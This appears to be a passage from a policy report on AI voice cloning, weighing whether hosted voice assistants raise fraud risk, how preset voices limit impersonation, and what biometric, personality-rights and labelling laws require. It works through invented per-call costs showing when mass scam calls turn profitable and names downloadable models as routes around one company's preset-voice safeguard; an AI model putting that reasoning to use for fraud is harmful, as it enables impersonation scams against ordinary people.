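There is a reasonable case that hosted assistants add to the risk of voice cloning. They can hold a conversation, respond within a fraction of a second and handle many calls at once, without the customer needing special hardware. If such an assistant also accepted any voice to imitate, one fraudster could run thousands of convincing conversations without hiring anyone to talk.

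Cheap automation would mainly add low-yield scams aimed at large numbers of people. Suppose, using invented prices, that a call costs $2 with a human caller and 30 cents with an assistant. A scam that takes $5,000 from one person in every 1,000 it calls brings in $5 per call, so it is profitable either way. If it succeeds only once in 5,000 calls, it brings in $1 per call and is profitable only with the assistant. Preset voices prevent the caller from sounding like a particular relative or manager, but they do not stop automated calls.

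The opposing argument is that a fraudster can use other tools. Many text-to-speech services sell voice cloning, and a fraudster can build such a service into a cascaded system. End-to-end models such as PersonaPlex, which anyone can download, are another option. PersonaPlex's copied voice deteriorates in long conversations, but a fraudulent call may be over by then.

The second argument is now stronger when applied to determined criminals. Without access to one company's assistant, they could still clone a voice, with some loss of convenience and quality. Preset voices probably still deter people with less skill or patience, and they keep the company's own product from becoming the easiest cloning tool. There are no figures on how many people fall into each group. Reports that named the software used in each fraud would help, as would counts of the cloning requests that companies refuse.

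Accidental imitation is a problem no matter how widely available voice cloning is elsewhere, because it can disturb users who never asked to hear their own voice. The relevant safeguards are those that keep an assistant in its assigned voice, whether that voice is a preset or an approved clone.

### What does the law require?

As of December 2026, the law is much clearer about deliberate cloning than about an assistant briefly reproducing its user's voice. The relevant rules cover biometric data, rights in a person's voice and the labelling of synthetic audio.

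In the EU, a voice recording of an identifiable person is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation, so a company needs a legal basis for processing it. A stricter rule, which usually means obtaining explicit consent, applies when a company processes biometric data to identify someone. This rule probably does not cover accidental imitation, because an assistant that converts speech into audio tokens does so to answer the speaker, not to identify them. It more likely covers a safeguard that compares voices to confirm who is speaking, such as a consent check.

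The United States relies largely on state law for biometric privacy. Illinois requires companies to inform people and get a written release before collecting a voiceprint, and lets individuals sue. Texas also requires notice and consent, but leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Neither law was written with audio tokens in mind. These tokens can carry enough detail to recognise a speaker, but developers make them to predict sound, so a court might or might not treat them as voiceprints.

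Google's AI Studio does not offer voice replication in several places, including Illinois, Texas, India, the UK and the European Economic Area, according to *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor* (Keverenge, 2026). Keverenge does not report a reason, but biometric privacy law is a plausible one, particularly for the two US states.

Rights in a person's voice mostly protect against public or commercial use. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers simulations of a voice as well as recordings. A Berlin court ruled in August 2025 that cloning a voice without permission violated the speaker's personality rights, according to PPC Land. A user whose voice an assistant reproduced in a private call would have a weaker claim under rules like these, because nobody published the result or used it to sell anything. The claim would be stronger if the company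 later released the recording.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio in a way that software can detect, and anyone who uses AI to produce a deepfake must generally disclose that it is artificial. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in May EU negotiators agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. OpenAI introduced its watermark for GPT-Live recordings on 31 July, two days before the original date, though it may have had reasons other than the Act.

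In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on robocalls apply to AI-generated voices, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to embed a disclosure in the audio they generate. Its starting date was also 2 August 2026, after a postponement.

Labels do little to help a user who hears an assistant speak in their voice, because the user already knows the speaker is an AI. They could help if the recording later reached somebody else. In the contract example, a surviving watermark on the word "yes" would be good evidence that the customer never said it.
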